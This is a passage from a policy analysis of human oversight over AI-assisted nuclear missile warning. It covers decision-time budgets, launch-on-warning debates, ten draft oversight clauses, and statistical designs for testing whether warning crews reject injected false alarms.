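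The same schedule fails for a submarine missile aimed at the silos. The President's six and a half minutes would have to begin between minute 1.5 and minute 3.5, before the alert arrives or just as it does. If the missile is aimed at Washington, they could begin at minute 6.5, but the radar check would finish at about that time, leaving no time for a conference. Officers resolved the 1979 alarm in six to eight minutes, which would have been soon enough in the first scenario but probably too late in this one.

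A requirement therefore cannot guarantee the same human checks for every warning. It would be more honest to list the checks for each scenario and state that a warning of a submarine attack will reach the President less thoroughly checked, so that the President could give it less weight.

### Would AI give leaders more time?

The case for AI is that software could detect an attack sooner and sort the data faster, so the President could start deliberating earlier. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the White House National Security Council, makes this case in the ChinaTalk interview. If people need a few minutes longer than a model to combine the intelligence, he says, "those few minutes matter a lot".

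The gain could be large for the President even if it is small compared with the whole flight. If assessment and conference take 16 of the 19 minutes in the stricter version of the budget, the President has 2.5 minutes after a 30-second briefing, which matches Lewis's estimate. If software cuts the assessment by four minutes, the President has 6.5 minutes, more than twice as long.

Chambers and colleagues write that in a large-scale attack, the missiles' flight time limits the decision time, and even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes". They suggest that the United States could instead give priority to reducing false alarms, partly by continuing to use several independent sources. Their argument is convincing for detection, which already takes only a few minutes, but less convincing for assessment, because flight time fixes the total time available but not how it is divided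 between officers and the President.

They make an exception for an attack on the national leadership by cruise missile or hypersonic glider, a maneuvering weapon that current radars and satellites are poorly placed to track. In such an attack, extra minutes might let the President escape. A President who expects to survive, and who has a successor and working backup communications, has less reason to order a launch at once.

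A second objection to the time-saving argument is that the saved minutes may go into responding faster. Shanahan quotes General Cotton telling the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". That could mean that the President starts deliberating earlier or simply that he decides earlier. Unless a rule reserves the saved minutes for human judgment, commanders could use them to launch sooner or to add another automated step.

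Rivals may also speed up their decisions. If each side expects the other to decide faster, each has a reason to shorten its own review, even though missile flight times stay the same. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

The saved minutes also have to come from someone, and in the example above they come from the officers who assess the warning. If those officers would have spent the time sorting clutter, nothing is lost. But if they would have called a radar site, the President gains four minutes to think about a warning that nobody has checked, and can't check it without the raw data. Anyone who claims that AI "adds decision time" should therefore specify who gets the time and what they can do with it.

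The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) found that the assumption that AI improves decision time remains "untested against alternative approaches" that might achieve similar benefits with less risk. This finding is about how AI compares with other ways to gain time, such as simpler technology, reorganization or a change of doctrine, not about whether anyone has tested AI's speed. The federation knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for making that comparison.

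The finding comes from a one-day workshop with 30 participants, so it is expert opinion, not an experimental result. Some participants thought using AI to lengthen the decision window would help. Others worried that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up conflicts, leaving leaders with less time than before.

Chambers and colleagues conclude that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit at the lowest cost. They recommend regular exercises for senior officials, reliable conference lines and a handbook that sets out what information a President would need in each kind of crisis. If advisers miss the call, as Blair reports, fixing the notification system might gain as many useful minutes as a faster classifier, without adding a new source of error to the warning. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two.

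### Changing the posture instead of the software

Launch on warning creates the deadline at minute 23 to 25. A President who intends to wait for the first detonations, or to ride out the attack, doesn't face that deadline. Critics of launch on warning therefore argue that changing the posture would gain far more time than any software could.

The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* asks the United States and Russia to give up only launch on warning and leave the rest of deterrence policy as it is, at little cost. Others want to "de-alert" the missiles by making physical changes that would take hours or days to reverse. Blair would go further by eliminating silo-based missiles, relying on submarines that can wait months for orders, and making protection of the command system the top spending priority.

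The idea has also had support from the political right. As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capability for a quick launch on warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", according to the National Security Archive. The United States has kept the capability.

Defenders of a prompt launch option answer that it helps prevent an attack. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia would be more optimistic about a first strike if it were sure of destroying the American missiles on the ground. The possibility that hundreds of them would be launched within minutes makes such a strike much harder to plan. Giving up the option could also make allies doubt American protection.

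They also argue that if missiles were taken off alert, both sides would hurry to put them back on alert in a crisis, and each would be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Crews who no longer trained for daily readiness might make more mistakes. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and a government review in 2010 also rejected de-alerting, although the commission wanted both the American and the Russian president to have more time. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) surveys this dispute between critics of high alert and defenders of deterrence, and aims to give leaders as much time as possible.

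The danger of a race to re-alert is a serious argument against disabling missiles, but not against ending plans to launch on warning, which would leave the missiles ready to fire. The objection about deterrence does apply, but Chambers and colleagues weaken it by saying that American forces are highly survivable and that the United States doesn't rely on launching on warning to deter an attack. If that is right, the option to launch on warning adds only a little deterrence. They would reply that the risk of a mistaken launch is also very low, so giving up the option would improve safety only slightly.

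The two sides also disagree about how much pressure the President is under now. Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the President and quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, on a Cold War system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still used this tactic, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues reported a year later that conference scripts had become more conversational and that training concentrated less on a massive attack. They interviewed 33 specialists, including retired STRATCOM commanders, but they worked under a Pentagon contract, while Blair was campaigning for change. An oversight body could settle much of this disagreement by reading the current scripts.

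AI could also undermine the alternative of relying on submarines, which makes sense only while an enemy can't find them. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably would weaken confidence in retaliation and increase the temptation to strike first. The two former officials in the ChinaTalk interview disagree about how soon this might happen. Vaddi doesn't think it is close, and expects AI to help hide submarines as well as find them. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and wouldn't bet on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years.

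On balance, the case for planning not to launch on warning is stronger than the case for disabling missiles. Such a plan removes the deadline that makes checks hard to fit in, and it leaves the forces intact, though a President who fears being killed or cut off may still want to act quickly. Someone who writes requirements for warning software can't set launch policy, but can ask the software's sponsors to compare the minutes it saves with the minutes a change of posture would gain.

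### Crises that last for days

Most situations in which a President might consider using nuclear weapons would probably develop more slowly than a missile flight. Chambers and colleagues describe three. In the most likely, an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and the President has hours or days to respond. In another, the United States considers destroying an adversary's nuclear forces before they can be used, perhaps in a war with North Korea, and has anywhere from minutes to days to decide. In the least likely, the United States launches its missiles before an incoming attack destroys them.

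In the two slower situations, the President would want to know what the adversary's strike had destroyed, what the adversary hoped to achieve, where its mobile launchers were and whether it was preparing to fire again. Satellites and radars can supply only some of this information. Most of it comes from intelligence, which software may already have sorted, translated or summarized. Intelligence processed by AI may therefore matter more than anything that happens in the last minutes of a missile warning.

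Chambers and colleagues want better intelligence on preparations for an attack so that officials can start planning before any missile is launched. They think false positives would do limited harm because the intelligence is meant to prompt planning, not a launch. That is too optimistic, because a false report of preparations can also make officers accept weaker sensor evidence later. If the report leads forces to disperse or go on alert, the adversary may respond in kind, which would seem to confirm the report.

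A deadline can also come from intelligence. Physics determines a missile's flight time, but a report that North Korea will move its launchers out of reach within two hours depends on a person's or program's interpretation of the evidence. If the report is wrong, the President may rush a decision that could have waited. Officials should therefore check the evidence for a deadline as carefully as the evidence for the threat.

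In a slow crisis, as in the case of the Chinese ship, analysts usually have time to go back to the original image or intercept, ask a colleague who hasn't seen the software's answer, and find out whether two reports rest on the same source. But a week-long crisis can still end with a missile warning, and Shanahan points out that there may then be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Analysts would need to have traced and labeled AI's influence in the days before.

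## Writing the oversight requirement clause by clause

None of the best-known rules on human oversight of AI would require a warning center to keep a line to a radar site, separate from its fusion software, or to give an officer enough time to use it. Several still contain parts that a drafter can reuse.

### What existing rules supply

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies only to weapons, so it does not cover warning software. Its more detailed provisions are the useful ones. Displays must show the system's status and be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. If an autonomous weapon's algorithms change so much that they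 fall outside the original approval, senior officials must review the weapon again.

That text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, so anyone citing the directive should check which version is in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the new version would guard against errors in targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems, as well as errors by the weapons.

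Congress may define "appropriate levels" itself. Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in June it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. Drafters who need a law already in force could look at section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which mandates systematic evaluation of military AI systems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

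Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals more directly with people who receive a machine's advice, although the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Developers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, as Skitka found when training students about such errors. The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, the second person adds little if both look at the same image.

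Lin proposes five principles for AI in the nuclear enterprise, including keeping meaningful human control of nuclear decision-making and judging the risks of AI in the context of a country's whole nuclear posture. The principles help drafters decide what a clause should achieve, but an inspector could not check a warning center against them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that evaluators measure how often a model makes things up, using data like those it would process in service. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the system to see how it and its operators behave. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would implement the framework. The proposal doesn't set error limits or establish what happens to a system that performs badly.

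The closest model comes from Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. "Meaningful human control" began as a standard for autonomous weapons, and they extend it to software that only advises. Decision-makers must be in a position to:

- assess whether the software has interpreted its data correctly
- form well-informed judgments about its recommendations
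- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the software's information and advice

They propose three ways to achieve this. Designers should allow for human limits, for instance by slowing down high-stakes decisions. Commanders should define who is responsible for what, and trainers should teach skepticism as well as procedure. This is a good account of what an officer needs, but a drafter still has to specify what equipment, how many minutes and which named people "in a position to" requires.

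### A vague clause and a testable one

NSPM-11 calls for "maintaining rigorous oversight" as the military deploys AI. Small Wars Journal points out that the memorandum doesn't specify who would conduct the oversight or what it would look like. The table applies the same idea to nuclear warning and puts a testable version beside it.

| Vague | Testable |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled warning systems will operate under rigorous human oversight. | Before a warning center confirms a missile alert, a named officer must compare it with the readings of at least one sensor that reach the officer without passing through the fusion software, and must record whether they agree. Until then, the center must mark the alert "not checked by a person". |

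An inspector can ask who the officer was, which sensor the officer used and what the record contains. Two inspectors who disagree about AI should still reach the same answers.

A center can follow the testable version mechanically and miss its purpose, so a general sentence about human judgment is worth keeping as a preamble to help people interpret the clauses in cases that nobody foresaw. The clauses should also cover staff and procedures. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organizations than on the capabilities of any one model.

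The model wording below is for the American chain. The numbers in it are starting points for negotiation.

### Clause 1: what counts as informing a decision

> This requirement applies to any software whose output can change a missile warning, an attack assessment, an intelligence judgment or a set of response options that reaches a person who advises on or decides nuclear use. It applies whatever the software was bought for, and whether or not it uses AI.

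Without this clause, a program bought for missile defense could feed information to a warning center without anyone reviewing it for that use. A chatbot that drafts intelligence reports would also escape review. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) writes that this kind of influence may matter more than giving AI direct authority over the weapons, because AI can shape what commanders believe.

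Shanahan also separates nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority, from the NC3 systems that make it possible. In Shanahan's account of the doctrine, decision-making includes assessment, review and consultation. A clause that covered only NC3 equipment could miss a model that an adviser consults during that process, or software that writes the response options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm.

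The broad scope has a precedent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, having a human in the loop has historically meant that a person verifies and analyzes the information from command systems and also makes the launch decision.

The drawback of this clause is a long inventory. The Federation of American Scientists says NC3 alone has over 200 components, and the clause adds intelligence tools. Applying the full requirement to every system may leave each with little attention, and it may discourage useful software. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool might let a president weigh alternatives more carefully than is possible in the few minutes now available. Clauses 2, 4, 5 and 6 should therefore apply only to missile warnings and attack assessments, while everything in the inventory should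 meet the clauses on sources, software changes and records.

### Clause 2: two channels without shared fusion software

> The officer who makes the attack assessment must have the readings of at least one sensor through a separate channel. That channel must not share message-processing equipment, or software for filtering, combining or scoring data, with the main display. Where both infrared and radar sensors can observe the attack, the separate channel must carry readings from the type that contributed less to the alert.

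This clause addresses the shared fault that cut the chance of a real attack from 91 to 9 percent in the earlier calculation. It mentions message equipment because in June 1980 the analysis was correct and the error arose afterwards. The clause singles out the software most likely to create false agreement rather than forbidding the channels to share anything, because two computers may well run the same operating system.

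The government would have to pay for a second display or voice line, and for crews at the sensor sites who can still read their own screens. Once the fused display works well, cutting those crews will look like an easy way to save money. Engineers can also object that the clause reduces accuracy, since the purpose of fusion is to find what no single sensor can establish. They are right about faint missiles, and the procedures need to address this, as discussed below with the other conflicts.

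### Clause 3: original data and provenance

> Within ten seconds, the officer must be able to open the readings behind an alert, the readings the software set aside, and the next most likely explanation. Every intelligence judgment must list its original sources, their dates, and each step AI performed.

An officer who could open the rejected alternatives might discover that sunlight glinting off clouds had made a satellite launch look like an attack. The second sentence would have led readers of the report on the Chinese ship back to the cargo manifest.

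Amoroso and colleagues give a psychological reason for the clause, citing Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information they have and treat missing information as if it didn't exist. An officer who sees a single smooth track can't tell from it that the software could have drawn a different one.

Storage and display design cost money, but secrecy is the greater difficulty, because a full list of sources could expose an informant or an intercepted line. The clause can allow a description such as "one intercept, dated 3 May, translated by software" in place of a name. Too much detail might also overwhelm officers when they have only minutes, so the clause requires data that an officer can open but leaves it off the main screen.

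### Clause 4: uncertainty, sensor health and exercises

> The display must show separately what each sensor has detected, which sensors should have detected the event but have not, which sensors are faulty or disconnected, and which data streams contain test or exercise data. It may show a confidence score only together with the number and kind of real events used to check that score.

The clause addresses test data being mistaken for a real attack, as happened in November 1979, and a monitoring program classifying a silent radar as broken. Agahi sees promise in AI that spots faulty sensors. The clause allows such AI to flag a sensor, but the sensor's readings must stay visible.

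Keeping this information current takes work, and a crowded screen can hide what matters. More seriously, a real attack might come during an exercise. Officers who saw an "exercise" label could dismiss the warning, and an adversary could time an attack to coincide with an exercise or try to forge the label. The label should therefore be attached to individual data streams, never to the whole screen, so that an unlabeled satellite detection still stands out.

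The marker also conflicts with surprise tests, since an officer who can see that an alarm is a test will not respond naturally. Testers should hide the marker from the crew only on a copy of the system that has no connection to the live chain.

### Clause 5: a human assessment before the machine's

> The software may alert an officer to an event, but it must withhold its classification and confidence score until the officer has recorded a first assessment or 45 seconds have passed. The first assessment must accompany the final one up the chain.

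An officer who first sees "ballistic missile, 97 percent" will probably start from that answer. Amoroso and colleagues call this anchoring, which means that later judgments stay closer to an initial reference point than they otherwise would. Hiding the label and the score withholds all the information the officer can do without, but the officer still knows from the alert that the software has found something worth showing.

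This clause can take up to 45 seconds, during which the officer lacks what may be the best information available. There is also little evidence that judging first helps, since Holbrook's participants did so and still usually gave in to the robot. The better argument for the clause is that it records when software changed an officer's mind. If negotiators need to make a concession, they should offer to drop this clause first.

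### Clause 6: minimum time and a safe default

> Procedures must reserve at least three minutes between the officer's first view of the sensor readings and the attack assessment, and at least six minutes between the end of the President's briefing and the last moment for an order. Time that software saves must go to these two periods first. If either period is not available, the center must still pass on the warning at once, marked "not fully assessed". No officer or program may describe the attack as confirmed or recommend a launch on the basis of that warning.

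The clause prevents commanders from using the saved minutes to launch faster, and it also addresses deadlines that people create themselves. Amoroso and colleagues recount press investigations in which anonymous sources described how Israeli officers reviewed bombing targets that software had proposed in Gaza. One source said reviewers usually spent about 20 seconds on a target. Another felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are accurate, pressure from superiors determined how quickly officers reviewed targets. A minimum time must therefore apply to commanders as well as software.

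The clause limits what the President's subordinates may present as established, without changing the President's authority. The warning still goes out immediately, so commanders can get bomber crews to their aircraft and the President to safety. Both steps can be reversed, although an adversary may see them and draw conclusions.

There is also a legal argument for the default, because time spent on verification helps a government meet the conditions for lawful self-defense. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers have done little work on cases where a state uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. The main argument against the default is that it may weaken deterrence.

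### Clause 7: authority to report doubt all the way up

> Any officer at a sensor site or warning center may attach a doubt to an alert, with a reason. The doubt must reach every person and machine that receives the alert, including the President. Others may answer the doubt but not remove it. The doubt does not delay the alert. Commanders may not rate officers by how many alerts they confirm or doubt.

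Patriot crews in 2003 followed an established practice of accepting the machine's classification. An officer in that position has a personal reason to keep quiet because, as Amoroso and colleagues explain, someone who overrides a system takes the blame if the override turns out badly, while someone who follows it can blame the AI. The last sentence of the clause reduces that incentive. Commanders could still judge officers by their accuracy in tests.

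This clause is probably the easiest of the ten to implement, since it needs little more than a field in a message and a rule for the conference. But officers may protect themselves by doubting everything. If they report doubt at the same rate for real and false alarms, the doubt has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the President judge whether an alarm is real. Requiring a reason, such as "no radar track" or "missile count changing erratically", makes it harder to record an empty doubt and speeds up the checking of a good one.

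### Clause 8: control of software changes

> Before anyone changes the software, thresholds or model of a warning system in service, the new version must process a fixed set of recorded and simulated events, and an official outside the development team must review every event that the old and new versions classify differently. A model may not retrain itself in service. The center must be able to return to the previous version within five minutes. An urgent security repair may enter service first if the center tells everyone who relies on the system and completes the review within 72 hours.

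This clause covers automatic retraining, which can change what a filter drops. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms "substantially differ", but a developer and an inspector could argue at length over what "substantially" means. A list of events that the filter classifies differently before and after retraining gives them specific cases to discuss.

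The Pentagon wants to develop software faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets those procedures, took effect on 8 September 2026. Faster coding produces more versions to review, and the reviewers may become the bottleneck.

A slow review can be dangerous because it delays the updates a filter needs to recognize a new missile. Until then, an "unknown" label gives some protection if the filter sends everything unfamiliar to an officer.

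### Clause 9: error limits

> Before a system enters service, the responsible official must set three limits: the share of real launches the software may reject or hide, the number of false alerts per month that may reach the assessing officer, and the share of false attack warnings that the software and crew together may pass on. If the system exceeds any limit, the center must stop using it to filter or rank alerts until it meets all three again.

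The first limit covers missed missiles, which developers' figures for false tracks don't include. The third is included because good software and good officers can still perform poorly together. The last sentence adds the consequence that the Federation of American Scientists' framework lacks.

Verifying a strict limit takes a lot of data. If the limit for missed launches is 1 percent, evaluators need 299 test launches without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the filter meets it, because a filter that misses 1 percent of launches has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 without a miss. If they allow one miss, they need 473 launches. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 launches without a miss, and even then the result holds only for missiles like those in the test.

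Critics can fairly call this false precision, because the most dangerous error, a shared fault, is too rare for evaluators to count. Clause 9 should cover the errors they can count, while the separate channel in clause 2 protects against shared faults even if nobody knows how often they occur.

### Clause 10: records

> The center must keep the following records for ten years: every reading the system received, including those it discarded; everything each officer saw; every assessment and the time it was made; and the software version in use. The center must also report every false warning that leads to a threat assessment conference. It must send the report to an inspector outside the chain of command within 30 days.

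Without records, an inspector would have to rely on officers' memories, and Mosier found that pilots' memories of their displays were unreliable.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. At the normal flow the Defense Innovation Unit expects for its planned fusion software, a day's data comes to 29 to 43 gigabytes. Even a whole day at the burst rate would produce only about 7 terabytes.

Security is a harder problem, because a complete record of what American sensors detected and missed would show adversaries how to avoid them. Officials will therefore resist releasing it, but inspectors can read it on site and publish only counts. Inspectors also need staff, and under the Senate draft much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds, according to Liang.

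### Where the clauses conflict

More data and checks take time, but a land-based missile leaves just enough time to meet the clauses. The officer sees the first readings by about minute 4, and the three reserved minutes end at minute 7. The radar report arrives by minute 12 at the latest, and comparing it with the alert takes at most another minute. The President's briefing must begin between minute 16.5 and minute 18.5, so at least 3.5 minutes remain for the conference.

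Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would improve this time budget. They argue that even a very accurate system will occasionally report missiles that aren't there. Because such a mistake could start a nuclear war, people have to verify the output, and checking may use up the time the software saved. They are probably right if an officer has to work out why an opaque model reached its answer. A call to a radar crew takes much less time and doesn't require the officer to understand the model. Their argument is therefore a reason to prefer clause 2 to any rule that makes officers study explanations.

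A submarine missile aimed at the silos would leave only four to seven minutes for assessment, conference, briefing and decision together, but clause 6 reserves nine. The default would therefore apply to every such warning. A drafter should state this openly, because an official who discovers it later will conclude that the requirement was carelessly written, or will quietly ignore it.

Separate channels can reduce accuracy when officers treat them as a veto. In the dim missile example, the infrared and radar readings are each 300 times as likely with a missile as without one. Neither reaches the alarm threshold of 500, but the fused display correctly raises an alert. The officer phones the radar site, and the crew answers "no alarm". In the earlier model, silence from a radar that should have detected something counts about 100 to 1 against an attack. If the officer treats the crew's answer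 as that kind of silence, radar evidence of 300 to 1 in favor of an attack becomes 100 to 1 against, an error by a factor of 30,000.

The crew should therefore report what is on the screen, for example "a weak return on that bearing", and the officer should pass on any disagreement without canceling the alert. Some precision is still lost, because a person can't combine two faint readings as well as software can, but that loss is reasonable in return for protection against a fault whose frequency nobody can measure.

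The default in clause 6 creates the hardest conflict. An adversary who learns that American officers will not confirm a submarine attack in time might think that a sudden strike on the silos would succeed. But the President could still order a launch, and the American submarines at sea would survive, so the adversary would have little reason to strike. Lin's principle of judging AI within the whole nuclear posture helps explain why the default suits some states better than others. The United States can risk waiting because many of its weapons would survive. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, so it would give up more by accepting the same default. A state that might lose its whole arsenal in one strike would probably refuse it.

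Keeping the default secret would weaken deterrence less than disclosing it, but a secret default could not reassure a rival who fears a mistaken American launch. The default seems worth adopting for the United States despite its effect on deterrence, though nobody has measured that effect and it remains a matter of judgment.

### If only three clauses can be had

The three clauses to keep are the separate channel, the minimum time with its default, and the authority to report doubt. The separate channel gives the officer the independent evidence needed to tell a shared fault from an attack. The minimum time lets the officer use that evidence, and the authority to report doubt lets it affect the warning assessment. The other clauses mostly improve the officer's judgment, which depends on these three.

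If only one clause can be kept, it should be the one requiring a separate channel. In the earlier calculation, one call to a crew with its own screen did far more to confirm a double alarm than a careful review of the fused display. The clause also works with a mediocre crew, since "we see nothing" is not a hard observation to make.

Clause 10, on records, nearly belongs among the three, because without records a government can claim to follow the other clauses and nobody can contradict it. An overseer who can watch exercises can do without records for a while, but one who can't should accept them in place of the minimum time, because they will at least show how little time officers get. Leaving out clause 1 is also risky, but a drafter can reduce the risk by naming the most important systems in the other clauses.

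Governments could offer some of this wording to one another. The Irregular Warfare Center finds that none of the three major powers has agreed on what meaningful human control means in operation, and Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified programs. Clauses 7 and 8 would suit an agreement because a state can promise to pass on officers' doubts and test new software without revealing what its sensors can see. Clause 2 would reveal more, since a rival would learn that a second channel exists and might look for it.

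## Testing whether the requirement is met

A warning center can formally comply with every clause of the requirement while its officers approve whatever the software shows them. The most direct way to test for this is to use *injected false alarms*, realistic but false warnings that testers insert into an exercise to see whether crews reject them.

### Designing the test

The test should run on a copy of the warning system that is disconnected from the live one. Crews work full shifts there under their usual procedures, mostly sorting routine tracks. Occasionally, a computer picks a serious event at random from a list. Crews know that false alarms and attacks can both occur, but not how many there will be or which are which. The people playing the radar site staff and the President's advisers shouldn't know either, because someone who knows an alarm is false may sound relaxed on the phone.

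The list needs at least four kinds of event:

- a false alarm on one channel, such as a glint that the infrared satellites report as a launch
- a fault in the fusion software that puts the same false attack on every fused display while the separate channel shows nothing
- an error that reaches every display, including the separate channel, but leaves some other clue, such as a missile count that jumps erratically
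- an attack that is real in the scenario, sometimes with a failed sensor or a faint radar return

Errors that reach every display are the hardest to score. If no clue to the error remains, a crew that rejects the alarm is guessing, and it would also reject a real attack that looked the same. Testers should therefore always leave a clue, ask the crew why it rejected the alarm, and count the rejection as a success only if the reason fits the evidence.

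Some test events should come at four in the morning, while the officer is running a telephone conference, to test tired and distracted operators as the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

Testers need to measure how often crews confirm a false alarm, how often they wrongly reject a real attack, how long they take, and whether an officer's doubt and the reason for it both reach the person playing the President. They should count warnings marked "not fully assessed" separately, because otherwise a crew could avoid every error by using that label each time.

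A hypothetical example with two crews shows why the first two figures should be considered together. Each crew faces 100 false alarms and 100 real attacks, and confirms or rejects each one.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms confirmed | 5 | 1 |
| Real attacks rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | 19 | 60 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 1/19 | about 1/2.5 |

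Crew B has fewer false alarms, and its confirmations are stronger evidence of an attack. But it rejects so many real attacks that its rejections are only weak evidence that there is no attack.

Testers should count how many doubts are passed on at each handover. Suppose officers at sensor sites record 20 doubts, of which 18 reach the warning center's commander, 9 reach the conference and 3 reach the President. Most are lost after the commander receives them, so an inspector would start by reading the conference script.

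### How many false alarms are enough

If crews wrongly confirm a share *p* of false alarms, the chance that they reject *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this failure rate is 5 percent, the chance of 59 straight rejections is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. By the same reasoning as for missed launches in clause 9, 59 rejections without a failure put the rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the number of false alarms needed for other limits and for tests that allow one or two failures.

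| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testing how often crews wrongly reject real attacks requires the same numbers of events, so testing both errors at the 5 percent limit requires at least 118.

Good crews often fail the shortest test, which requires 59 alarms without a failure. A crew with a true failure rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of passing. Its chance rises to 76 percent if testers allow one failure in 93 alarms, and to 87 percent if they allow two in 124. Officials have to choose the plan beforehand and count every attempt, because retries make it easier for a worse crew to pass. A crew that fails 5 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-alarm test in one attempt, but a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in three.

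The alarms must also be independent, which is hard to achieve because a crew that handles one alarm well will tend to handle the next one well. Suppose a center has five crews, and each rejects one injected false alarm a month for a year, for a total of 60 rejections. If results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the 60 by 1 + (11 × 0.2), which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent alarms. Nineteen rejections rule out only a failure rate above about 15 percent. Testing more crews helps more than testing the same crews more often.

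A result for a mixture of alarms also does not apply to each kind of alarm in the mixture. If only 10 of the 59 alarms involved a shared fault, the failure rate for shared faults could still be as high as 26 percent. Each important kind of error therefore needs its own set of 59 alarms.

A 5 percent limit for each kind of error, which testers check again after major software changes, is probably the strictest that a center could meet and an inspector could verify. In the earlier calculation, two alarms through shared software meant a 9 percent chance of attack. If a crew confirms 99 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of such false alarms, its confirmation raises that chance to 66 percent. If it confirmed only 1 percent of the false alarms, the chance would rise to 91 percent. A 1 percent limit is clearly worth having, but testing it at 60 alarms a year would take about five years even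 if every alarm were independent, and the software would have changed several times by then.

### Why drills flatter the result

Crews in a simulator expect trouble and watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night, because they may face a serious alarm every month instead of once in a career. Commanders may send their best people or have crews rehearse last year's scenarios. Designers can include only the faults they have thought of, and crews learn what simulated data look like. It is also easier to dismiss an attack warning when nobody will die if the crew is wrong.

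Testers can reduce these effects by drawing crews at random from the duty roster, using each scenario only once, including long quiet stretches, and reporting results separately for the first serious event of each shift, which comes before the crew has become alert. They can't remove the effects, so drill results are close to a best case. A crew that accepts false alarms in a simulator would probably accept them on duty too, but passing the drill is weaker evidence that a crew would reject them on duty.

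A surprise test on the live system would be very dangerous, though more realistic. In November 1979, test data reached NORAD's live display, and aircraft took off in response. Even if testers told the crew the truth within a minute, another command post might already have acted, and a rival might have seen it act.

The simulator therefore needs its own computers, network and telephone exchange. Its recordings should carry a permanent marker that the live system would display if the recordings ever entered it. Every call can begin with the word "exercise", because the crews already know that they are in a simulator and the word doesn't reveal which events in the scenario are false.

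The copy of the software used in the test must match the version used on watch. Before each test, an inspector should compare the digital fingerprints of the two versions. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. Otherwise, a center could pass the test with one version and use a different one on watch.

### Signs that review has become a formality

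Between tests, inspectors can look for warning signs in the records that clause 10 requires. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives possible ways to check whether that explanation applies.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officers agree with the software almost every time | The software is almost always right | Do the same officers reject injected false alarms? |
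| Reviews take only a few seconds | Most events are routine, and experienced officers recognize them at once | Do reviews take longer when the sensors disagree? |
| Nobody has recorded a doubt | Officers settle doubts by phone before writing anything down | Can inspectors hear the doubts on recordings of the voice lines? |
| Most first assessments arrive just as the 45 seconds run out | Officers use all the time they have | Did they open any sensor readings before then? |
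| Officers give the same reason again and again | The form offers a short menu of reasons | Does the reason match what was on the screen? |

Officials are most likely to quote the agreement rate, which is nearly useless by itself. Suppose the software is right about 999 of the 1,000 alerts in a month. An officer who accepts every answer without looking agrees with it 100 percent of the time, while an officer who catches the one mistake agrees 99.9 percent of the time.

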